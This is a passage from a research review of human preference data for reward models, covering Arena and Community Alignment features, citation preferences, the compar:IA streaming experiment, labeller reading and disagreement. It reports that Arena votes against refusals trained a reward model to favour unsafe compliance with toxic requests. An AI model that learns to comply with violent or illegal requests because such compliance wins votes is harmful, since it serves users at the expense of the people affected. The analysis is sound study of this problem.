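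| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of a list | −48 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

In almost all the datasets, people favour responses that address the question directly, and they favour structured formatting over paragraphs, although a minority of labellers in Community Alignment preferred prose. Most of the other effects are specific to one dataset.

Some features help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. The researchers compared the datasets by having a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Jokes and an informal tone helped a response on Reddit and in Arena, but hurt it in HH-RLHF and PRISM. A critical stance that emphasises negative consequences helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment. The sharpest conflict was over refusals. Arena's voters penalised them more than any other feature, while Anthropic's labellers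 preferred a refusal when the request was violent or illegal.

These differences don't necessarily mean that the groups have opposite tastes, because the same person could plausibly vote one way on Reddit and the other way in PRISM. An Arena voter wrote the request and presumably wanted it fulfilled. On Reddit, the responses are comments by other people, and users upvote them for entertainment as well as advice. PRISM encouraged people to discuss subjects like abortion and religion, where many people who enjoy jokes elsewhere would not welcome a flippant reply.

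Developers often combine several datasets to train one reward model. If the votes in those datasets conflict and the prompts don't make the context clear, the votes may partly cancel out, or what the model learns to prefer may depend on how many pairs came from each dataset.

### Relabelling Arena's refusals

A developer who knows about a feature can also change the labels on the pairs where it appears. Movva and colleagues inspected the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Typically, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the highest values for this feature, so that the refusal became the chosen response, and trained a small reward model on the altered data.

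The reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions in the benchmark RewardBench 2. Guessing would score 25%, so the model systematically favoured unsafe responses. After the relabelling, it scored 46.2%. Its performance on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

The reward model still failed more than half of the safety questions. But the effect was large given that the 1,000 reversed labels were a tiny fraction of the votes in the study's two Arena releases, which contain roughly 240,000 before filtering. Arena ranks models by these votes, so reversing the labels also changes the leaderboard. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on Arena's rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro.

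The test is good evidence that the votes against refusals had made the reward model unsafe, whatever people's reasons for casting them. But it requires the researchers to overrule the voters, which is easy to justify for toxic requests and would be harder to justify for, say, the dislike of formal language. In Coyne's terms, the researchers treated the voters as stand-ins for the designers, who may correct the voters' mistakes.

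### Citations

When AI research assistants cite their sources, labellers can judge the citations too. Most preference datasets can't be used to study this criterion, because the responses in them contain no citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found only two suitable datasets. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 by annotators with PhD-level training.

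The researchers distinguished the number of citations from their diversity. A response that cites ten papers once each is far more diverse than one that cites a single paper ten times, though both have ten citations. Each effect below is the change, in percentage points, in a response's chance of winning when the difference in a feature between the responses increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
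|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

So people tended to prefer a response that drew on more sources, but not one that only cited the same sources more often. They also penalised mismatches, which is reassuring because mismatches can be a sign of invented references. The four LLM judges in the study also tended to prefer diverse citations, but they didn't strongly penalise mismatches. Unlike the human judges, they had no access to the sources.

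The SciArena estimates are small but probably more trustworthy than the ResearchQA ones. If a strong model writes better answers and also cites more widely, citation diversity will predict wins even if labellers ignore the citations. For SciArena, Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression with terms for the models that wrote the responses and for the type of question. Every ResearchQA pair compares the same two models, but the ResearchQA regression has no term for which model wrote which response, so some of its large effects could reflect a general preference for one model.

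### When a feature stands in for something else

All of these regressions find correlations, so the weight on any feature can reflect the effect of something the researchers left out. They worked from the text of the responses, for instance, so they couldn't have detected an effect of how quickly an answer appeared on the screen. Movva and colleagues hold only length constant when they estimate each effect, so their figure for refusals in Arena may overlap with the 21-point penalty they found for cautious, noncommittal wording.

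Li and colleagues tested whether changing a response's properties would change how often it won. They instructed models to display either the three properties that voters had favoured most for that type of request or the three they had favoured least. Two of the researchers then compared the results with GPT-4-Turbo's answers to 80 prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo normally won 23.75% of these comparisons. Its win rate fell to 3.75% with the unpopular properties but rose only to 25% with the popular ones. In this small test, it was much easier to use the regression to make responses worse than to make them better.

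Community Alignment provides the clearest example of a misleading feature. Responses that emphasised environmental sustainability suffered a penalty of 34 percentage points. The labellers were probably judging relevance rather than rejecting environmentalism, as 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the model had brought up sustainability where nobody had asked about it, because it had been prompted to express diverse values. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. Another user, a beginner, wanted to build a website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of having one.

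A reward model trained on these votes has no access to that explanation, so it could learn to give lower scores to any response that mentions sustainability, even when the user asks how to reduce their carbon emissions.

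## Does the speed or display of an answer change the vote?

An answer can be fast because it arrives quickly or because it is quick to read. The 53-word necklace answer is faster than the 356-word one in both ways, since it takes a chatbot less time to write and a labeller less time to read. The main evidence on arrival comes from the French arena compar:IA, where the same answer sometimes appeared gradually and sometimes all at once. Researchers have studied reading by tracking which words labellers look at before they choose.

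### Answers that appear at once

The French government runs compar:IA, which works much like Arena. Its designers expected slow answers to be at a disadvantage because visitors may perceive faster responses as "more fluent or reliable" (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026).

In March 2026 the arena began storing answers to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random between replaying a stored answer and having the model write a fresh one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used this random choice as an experiment. Fresh answers streamed, appearing piece by piece as the model wrote them. Replays were supposed to imitate this with short pauses, but a server fault made the pauses too brief. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer.

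Among answers to the same prompt, being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. This estimate comes from 1,005 decisive votes, those that picked a winner instead of declaring a tie. Replays won 22% of the decisive votes when they faced fresh answers.

The random draw makes this a test of the display rather than the wording, because nobody selected weaker answers for replay. Of the replays, 93% were word-for-word copies of an answer that the same model had streamed to an earlier visitor, and most of the others probably copied answers that are missing from the public data. Chen and colleagues also held the wording fixed by comparing 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when replayed. On average, the same text won 57% of these votes when it streamed and 29% when it was a replay. The display wasn't fully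 random in this second comparison, because a text always streamed the first time, but differences in wording can't explain the gap. The penalty for replays was still 24.7 points after the researchers excluded time-sensitive prompts, so outdated answers don't explain it either.

Visitors could attach tags to their votes. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often they gave each tag to a replay than to a streamed answer.

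| Tag | Answers to the same prompt | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

Appearing faster doesn't make a text less complete or less correct, yet the tags, taken at face value, suggest that the replays lost on completeness and accuracy. Visitors may have misjudged the text, or chosen tags to justify a vote cast for another reason. The data don't show which, and both are a problem for developers who want to use tags to record criteria.

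Part of the penalty for replays came from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still streaming. Visitors could also give single answers a thumbs-up, which they did for 5.6% of answers when both answers were fresh. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay next to a fresh answer, and 1.4 points lower for a replay next to another replay, where neither answer was streaming.

The experiment covers only prompts that visitors entered repeatedly, many of them short questions such as what the capital of France is. Ten prompts account for 62% of the answers. The effect might differ for unusual or demanding questions. The estimated penalty was 48 points for long answers and 19 points for short ones, but these estimates are too imprecise to establish a trend.

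A reward model receives no information about how an answer appeared on the screen, so the display is another form of hidden context. If half the votes on a text came from streams and half from replays, its win rate would be about 43%. The reward model could then learn to score the text below rivals that the text usually beats when streamed. Developers who use compar:IA's public data can avoid this, because the data mark which answers were replays.

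### Answers that stream slowly

Chen and colleagues also studied answers that streamed but took longer than usual, in 324,029 conversations from February 2025 to May 2026. Slow answers tend to be long or to come from models that reason before they reply, so they measured how much longer each answer took than was typical for the same model, answer length and amount of reasoning. To separate delay from the difficulty of the question, they then used congestion, since a model that was slow for other visitors on a given day was probably slow for this visitor too, whatever they had asked.

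Delays from congestion had no detectable effect on the vote. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of doubling an answer's response time is −5.4 to +1.4 percentage points, which rules out a large reward for slowness but not a modest penalty. When people rated individual answers, slower ones received slightly fewer thumbs-up and slightly more thumbs-down, which suggests a small penalty.

Delay did affect whether visitors asked a second question. About 23% did, and doubling the wait lowered this share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, the share was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the fastest tenth.

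The researchers found a similar effect in 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Users were less likely to send another message after congestion had slowed a reply. There is no obvious reason why congestion would help people get what they need sooner, so satisfaction seems unlikely to explain why they stopped.

In the Bradley–Terry model, votes depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If a delay to both answers lowers their scores equally, it doesn't affect the vote, so votes can't show how much the wait annoyed visitors. The effect of delaying only one answer may also partly cancel out, because anyone who wants to compare the two in full has to wait for the slower one.

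Some arenas deliberately remove arrival time from the comparison. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers programmers two code suggestions and shows neither until both are ready. But the longer the pair took to appear, the less likely programmers were to accept either suggestion. A developer who trained only on choices between the suggestions would miss this effect. To decide whether a better answer is worth another 30 seconds, the developer needs a different measure, such as how often people continue the conversation.

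### Visible effort or easier reading?

Chen and colleagues consider two explanations for the penalty on replays. People who watch an answer unfold may believe that more work went into it. Text that appears at a readable pace may also be easier to follow, whereas readers may skim a block that appears all at once.

Some experimental evidence suggests that visible effort improves ratings. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word and then streamed at a fixed pace. The same model wrote all the answers, but people rated them as less thoughtful after 2 seconds than after either longer delay, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. They also rated answers as less useful after 2 seconds than after 9. Of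 the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% interpreted it as the AI thinking or processing.

This doesn't contradict the congestion results, because Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, whereas congestion lengthened the time until the last word. The median answer on compar:IA already took 20 seconds. Tan's participants also rated a single assistant rather than choosing between two answers.

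Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, provide some evidence that people rate text higher when its display makes it easier to read. They randomly paired texts with display styles and asked 297 people to rate them. A pace of 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read, got the highest ratings for both comfort and quality, ahead of 160 and 6,000 words a minute. The effect on quality was small, with display style accounting for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, even though two of the five styles showed the characters backwards or in random order. Some participants also took a slow display as a sign of greater accuracy or detail, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of ease of reading from that of apparent effort.

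Both laboratory effects look small compared with a drop of 25.8 points. But a side-by-side vote may magnify small differences, because two answers to an easy question are often nearly equal in other respects.

The compar:IA data can't show whether visible effort or easier reading explains the effect, because a replay simultaneously changed the pace, the way the text unfolded and the time visitors had to follow it. Chen and colleagues propose showing people the same answer either at a readable pace or mostly in a final burst, and telling half of them that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. Visible effort would be the better explanation if this information weakened the effect while the text remained just as comfortable to read, whereas easier reading would be the better explanation if the effect survived.

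### What labellers read before they choose

The evidence on reading time is less direct. Zhou and colleagues cite a reading speed of 200 to 400 words a minute for good readers. At that pace, the long necklace answer takes roughly one to two minutes to read, and the short one takes 8 to 16 seconds. But Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that some compar:IA visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully.

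In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied what labellers read when judging 1,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. They recruited 300 native English speakers, who each received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. Three labellers judged each pair. All the text on the screen was blurred, and labellers had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. This let the researchers record which words each person read, in what order and for how long.

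In 54% of trials, labellers went back to the prompt or a response after moving on. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. Of the labellers who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, perhaps as a final check. Re-reading was more common among labellers who agreed with each other, but those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often, which suggests that they found the choice difficult.

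Labellers rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. On average they skipped 21.7 words in rejected responses and 15.6 in chosen ones. The researchers suspect that people often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it. The recordings don't rule out the possibility that some labellers rejected a response because they never reached its best part.

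Revealing blurred text with a mouse is slow and unnatural, so the method may have encouraged skipping. But Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, found a similar pattern with ordinary text. For a dataset of 695 comparisons, they used webcams to estimate where paid workers were looking and recorded their mouse movements. The workers paid most attention to the early part of a response, and some barely read the responses. The further they read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it. A model trained mainly on this gaze and mouse data predicted 64% of the choices, while models with only the text predicted about 55%.

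A preference label may therefore carry little information about the end of a long answer. Suppose the 356-word necklace answer closed with a warning about nickel allergies. A labeller who stopped halfway through the list couldn't reward the warning, or penalise it if it were wrong. They might still vote for the answer because the list looked thorough. The reward model receives the whole answer with the label, so it could learn to give higher scores for material that the labeller never read.

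Agreement between labellers doesn't show that they read the responses carefully. De Langis and colleagues found that people who read less of the text didn't disagree more often, and three labellers who all skip the same error can still agree on the winner. Partial reading could also be a bigger problem in practice than in their study, which excluded the longest tenth of the items and used responses averaging about 136 words.

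Labellers who skip text may also miss some of the inconvenience of a long answer. A labeller can stop reading once they have decided, but a user who needs a detail from the last paragraph has to find it. This could help explain why longer responses tend to win despite taking more time to read, but neither reading study tested it.

De Langis and colleagues suggest encouraging labellers to read both responses to the end, for instance by asking comprehension questions about the later parts. The labels would then better reflect details near the end, but they would come from people who read more carefully than many users do.

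## Do labellers disagree by mistake or because they want different things?

Two labellers can read both responses in full and still choose different ones. One of them may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a false claim or misreading the prompt. Or both may have chosen well by their own criteria, because one wanted detail and the other wanted a quick answer. Averaging the votes works well for correcting mistakes, but not for resolving differences in what people want.

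Researchers still hold both views. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise, and warns that reward models memorise the errors. That estimate assumes each pair has a correct label, although the paper acknowledges that preference data rest on subjective evaluation. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to research on language data since 2015 that traces disagreement to ambiguous texts, different interpretations and different values. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a compromise that filters out logically inconsistent labels and treats the remaining conflicts as subjective. But a labeller can overlook a false claim and still give logically consistent labels, so this method could treat that mistake as a subjective difference.

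### How often labellers diverge

Zhang and colleagues, who gave the necklace example, counted diverging preferences in two datasets. MultiPref's labellers compared the two responses directly. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 American crowdworkers, three to five for each pair, who scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred a slight preference from a one-point difference and a significant preference from a larger one.

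Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if labellers preferred opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Labellers had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The original HelpSteer2 release left out pairs with high disagreement, as one would if disagreement were a defect, and Zhang and colleagues put them back.

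Fairly rare mistakes could produce figures as high as these. Suppose that one response in every pair is plainly better and that each of four labellers independently picks the wrong one 12% of the time. The four would then split on about 40% of pairs. (This ignores ties and the strength of preferences.) To choose between the two explanations, we need to know why labellers disagreed as well as how often.

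### What the diverging pairs look like

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. The table gives the share of sampled pairs in which each cause appeared.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | What "pretend you are a PostgreSQL server" means | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 or 53 words about necklaces | 38% | 44% |
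| Format | A comparison of two hot pots as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained at two technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or call it impossible | 4% | 4% |
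| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a loaded question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | A wrong algorithm from number theory | 14% | 24% |

The categories overlap, so each column adds up to about 160%. Three of the researchers also sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they agreed on the causes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. So even people who had studied these disagreements often differed about their causes.

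Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. This is compatible with the finding that longer responses win more often, because many people can prefer brevity even if the average preference is for length. The columns differ partly because the datasets use different prompts. For instance, MultiPref's labellers disagreed more about refusals partly because the dataset includes prompts that Anthropic collected to study harmful requests.

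The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preferences rather than labellers' errors, because factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of the cases. If that is right, standard reward models and LLM judges handle these cases badly, because they usually pick a clear winner even when labellers' preferences differ.

However, as with the necklace pair, the researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses. The taxonomy covers only pairs on which labellers diverged, and responses also differ in length and format when labellers agree. The taxonomy therefore can't show that a difference in length makes labellers more likely to diverge.

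The taxonomy also has no category for labellers' own mistakes. Its "errors" are false or broken passages in the responses, which some labellers may have missed and others may have considered unimportant. Researchers can't tell from reading a pair of responses whether a labeller misread the prompt or chose carelessly. The taxonomy makes it plausible that people could disagree in good faith about most of these pairs, but it doesn't establish that the labellers did.

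### Answers without a preference behind them

Both explanations assume that every labeller had a preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption with evidence from survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Later work suggested that people often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form an opinion only when asked, based on whatever comes to mind. For example, people judge a treatment differently when told it has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate.

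Ghafouri and colleagues use these findings to distinguish four kinds of response.

| Kind | What lies behind the response | How to recognise it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | The same person gives very different answers, and the content offers no plausible reason to care | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot | The answer changes with the wording, or with which of several reasonable considerations is on the person's mind | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
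| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a badly designed task | The answer makes no sense, such as a high score for an obvious failure, or depends on the order of the options | Fix the task or screen the labellers |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value | The answer is stable over time and across wordings, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do | Train on it, and preserve differences between people |

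They applied this scheme to PRISM, in which people rated responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference that hadn't settled yet.

One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they can't think of a preference that would explain it. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference because the reply could seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another. A reply that only repeated the prompt received scores of 47 and 1, which they attribute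 to inattention or confusion.

These cases show that some ratings are unstable, but not how many. The researchers looked only at cases with large differences, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings. Like the taxonomy of diverging pairs, the classification relies on researchers guessing other people's reasons. For instance, the person who rated the greeting might have been comparing it with other replies they had just read.

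A constructed preference depends on the context in which someone chooses, so it is neither a mistake nor a fixed desire. Someone may like the detail of the long necklace answer when they have time to read it and resent its length when they don't. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a person chooses one response in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it. They object to treating it the same as a choice made by someone who has no preference, or whose choice depends on an irrelevant detail of the wording.

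They also describe labellers who are consistent but answer different questions. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If these labellers disagree, the developer may need to clarify the question rather than personalise the chatbot. Different interpretations can be hard to separate from different wants, since a labeller may read "helpful" as "informative" because they want information from a chatbot.

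### Does removing inconsistent labellers change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) to test the effects of inconsistency. In that study, 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Li, Mire and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline prompts.

No one in the study rated an identical prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

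inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the person's ratings

A value near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most people averaged less than 1, so their ratings were at least somewhat more consistent within a theme.

Removing the more inconsistent people seems to have changed the majority verdict on about 11% of prompts, not the 18.6% that the paper reports. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating exceeded 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the people, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The reported figure may come from adding the two counts, which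 gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

Even this smaller effect doesn't show that the removed ratings were invalid. With borderline prompts and only five voters, a small change in who votes can easily reverse a majority. The measure can also penalise people with clear principles. Someone who considers most questions about privacy harmless but a few very dangerous will give widely spread ratings within that theme, and might give the same ratings a month later.

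The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, which the researchers interpret as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. Differences in strictness could help explain this gap. A strict person who rates nearly everything in a theme as dangerous will have little variance within it, while a permissive person who makes exceptions will have more. The ratio may therefore partly measure how strict people are, in which case removing people with high ratios would remove one side of a real disagreement.

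A more direct test used three pairs of differently worded prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, someone rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other 0. This is better evidence of instability, but only if the prompts were equivalent. The average ratings for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so many people may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers did not.

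All of these ratings concern the harmfulness of prompts. People may be more consistent, or less, when they choose between two answers about necklaces.

### The same pairs in two formats

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested whether disagreement depends on the responses, the labellers or the format of the task. The study took 720 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 computer science students. Two students judged each pair twice, at different times and in a different format each time. In one format, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose one or neither, and said whether the winner was a little or much better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

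The table compares the preferences students expressed directly with those implied by their separate ratings. "Compatible" also includes cases where at least one judgement was "no preference".

| Comparison | Same preference | Same or compatible | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, separate ratings | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |
| Two students, direct choices | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| One student, separate ratings and direct choices | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |

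A student's preferences in the two formats matched 60% of the time, barely more often than two different students made the same direct choice. The difference looks somewhat larger in the kappa values. Still, if stable personal tastes had decided most of these judgements, we would expect students to agree with themselves much more than with each other.

The pairs that caused strong disagreement also changed with the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a pair ambiguous if two students' judgements of it were at least three points apart. The overlap between the sets of ambiguous pairs in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. How much students disagreed on a pair in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with how much they disagreed on it in the other. The researchers conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends more on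 the design of the task than on the individual pairs.

They also had language models with up to 8 billion parameters judge the pairs. These models agreed with each other more than the students did. The overlap between the models' ambiguous items and the students' was below 0.07, so disagreement between these models poorly predicted where people would disagree.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's results show that the disagreement is unstable, but they don't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency, because the students never judged the same pair twice in the same format. If the students' answers vary from day to day, different items would be ambiguous the second time even if the format stayed the same. Only two students judged each pair, so one changed answer can turn an agreement into a disagreement.

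The results also make MultiPref and HelpSteer2 harder to compare. MultiPref's labellers compared responses directly, while HelpSteer2's preferences come from separate ratings of each response. This difference in format could explain some of the gap between 39% and 24%, and a pair that diverges in one format might not have diverged in the other.

### Asking the same labeller again

The most direct way to separate lasting disagreement from random variation is to show labellers the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Ten people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged 75 of the comparisons again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called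 it slightly better.

These people had asked the questions themselves, so they didn't have to guess what somebody else wanted. Yet their preferences changed or disappeared in about a third of cases. The sample is too small for a precise estimate. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, though it would make sense for people to waver more when the responses seem nearly equal.

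To find out how much disagreement is lasting, a researcher needs to know how often different people disagree as well as how often individuals change their minds. Saravanan and colleagues proved that

D_different − D_same = τ / 2

D_different is the probability that two different labellers choose opposite responses, and D_same is the probability that one labeller does so when asked twice. A vote for one response counts as +1 and a vote for the other as −1. A labeller's average vote is the average they would reach if they judged the pair many times, and τ is the variance of these averages across labellers. It is zero if all labellers have the same average vote, even if they often change their choices.

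Three different populations could produce the 70% necklace vote. The gap is 42 percentage points if every labeller has a fixed favourite, zero if every labeller picks the long answer 70% of the time, and 12 points if 60% of labellers pick at random.

None of the studies above measured both rates on the same pairs in the same format. The people in the memory study each judged answers to their own questions, so the study has no rate of disagreement between people to compare with the 68%. We can't use the rate from another dataset either, because both rates depend on how similar the responses are.

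A precise estimate for every pair would also take far more votes than developers normally collect. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 512 single votes per pair and up to 64 repeats, whereas MultiPref has four votes per pair. Developers could instead group similar pairs and check, for example, whether labellers repeat their choices more reliably when the responses differ in length than when one contains an error. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They calculate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

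However, labellers can also repeat their mistakes. Someone who believes a false claim will probably still believe it three days later, and someone who always picks the response on the left will make the same choices again if the order stays the same. Researchers therefore also need to check whether a labeller's choices follow a meaningful pattern across prompts. If the person who chose the 53-word necklace answer also prefers short answers to other casual questions, a preference for brevity explains that choice better than a mistake does.

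Some of the disagreement in the PluriHarms harm ratings is systematic. Li and colleagues found that people's backgrounds and psychological traits, including combinations of traits, explained only about 7% of the variance in ratings. For example, more educated people tended to give lower ratings, and people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. Models adapted to individuals also predicted their ratings better than unadapted models.

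The equivalent test for helpfulness is whether each labeller weighs criteria such as brevity and detail consistently from one pair to the next. MultiPref suits this test because each labeller judged about 225 pairs on average. A researcher can count how often the labellers who voted against the long necklace answer also voted against long answers elsewhere.

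## Can people say which criteria guide their choices?

If people who chose the 53-word necklace answer could reliably say that they wanted something brief, developers could record that reason with the vote, which would be quicker than inferring it from dozens of other choices. But people are sometimes wrong about why they chose something, and psychologists still disagree about how often.

### How well people know their own reasons

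*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

People also named influences that had made no difference. In another experiment, students read an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib and found it just as moving. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices as an outsider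 might, by looking for a plausible cause. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise.

These experiments don't show how often people are wrong, because the researchers picked situations in which they expected mistakes. They also accepted that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found much better self-knowledge in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. People made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each with values for nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Excluding people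 who had relied on a single attribute, and so only had to name it, lowered the correlation only slightly. People also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they probably weren't just inferring the weights from their own behaviour.

However, this task was easier to report on than a comparison of chatbot responses, because the screen listed the attributes that the researchers later asked about. A labeller comparing two responses has to judge how informative or well written each one is before weighing those qualities.

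### Inferring qualities from cues

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, based on an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider, describes judgments of this kind. People can't observe the quality they care about, so they infer it from visible cues that are imperfectly related to it. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from 1955, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four aspects of each patient's responses to an inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' IQ scores was 0.47.

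Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, describe a person's judgment as a weighted sum of cues, much as regressions predict votes from the features of a response. A second weighted sum predicts true quality from the same cues. Comparing the two sets of weights shows whether the person relies on the cues that predict quality.

Someone comparing the necklace answers might take length as a sign that an answer is informative. If they chose the 356-word answer and said it was more informative, they would be describing their impression truthfully, but without mentioning that the answer's length had created it. A developer who recorded "informative" as the reason wouldn't know that length had influenced the vote.

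### What PRISM's participants said and rewarded

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers compare people's stated criteria with their ratings. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, recruited in late 2023. Before talking to the chatbots, participants used sliders to rate how important various attributes were to them, such as whether a model "produces factual and informative responses". They then held up to six or seven conversations, in which they wrote the first prompt themselves and up to four models answered it. Participants rated each response on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Afterwards, they rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing their favourite.

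Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good. The reasons participants gave after a conversation correlated only weakly with the priorities they had stated in the survey.

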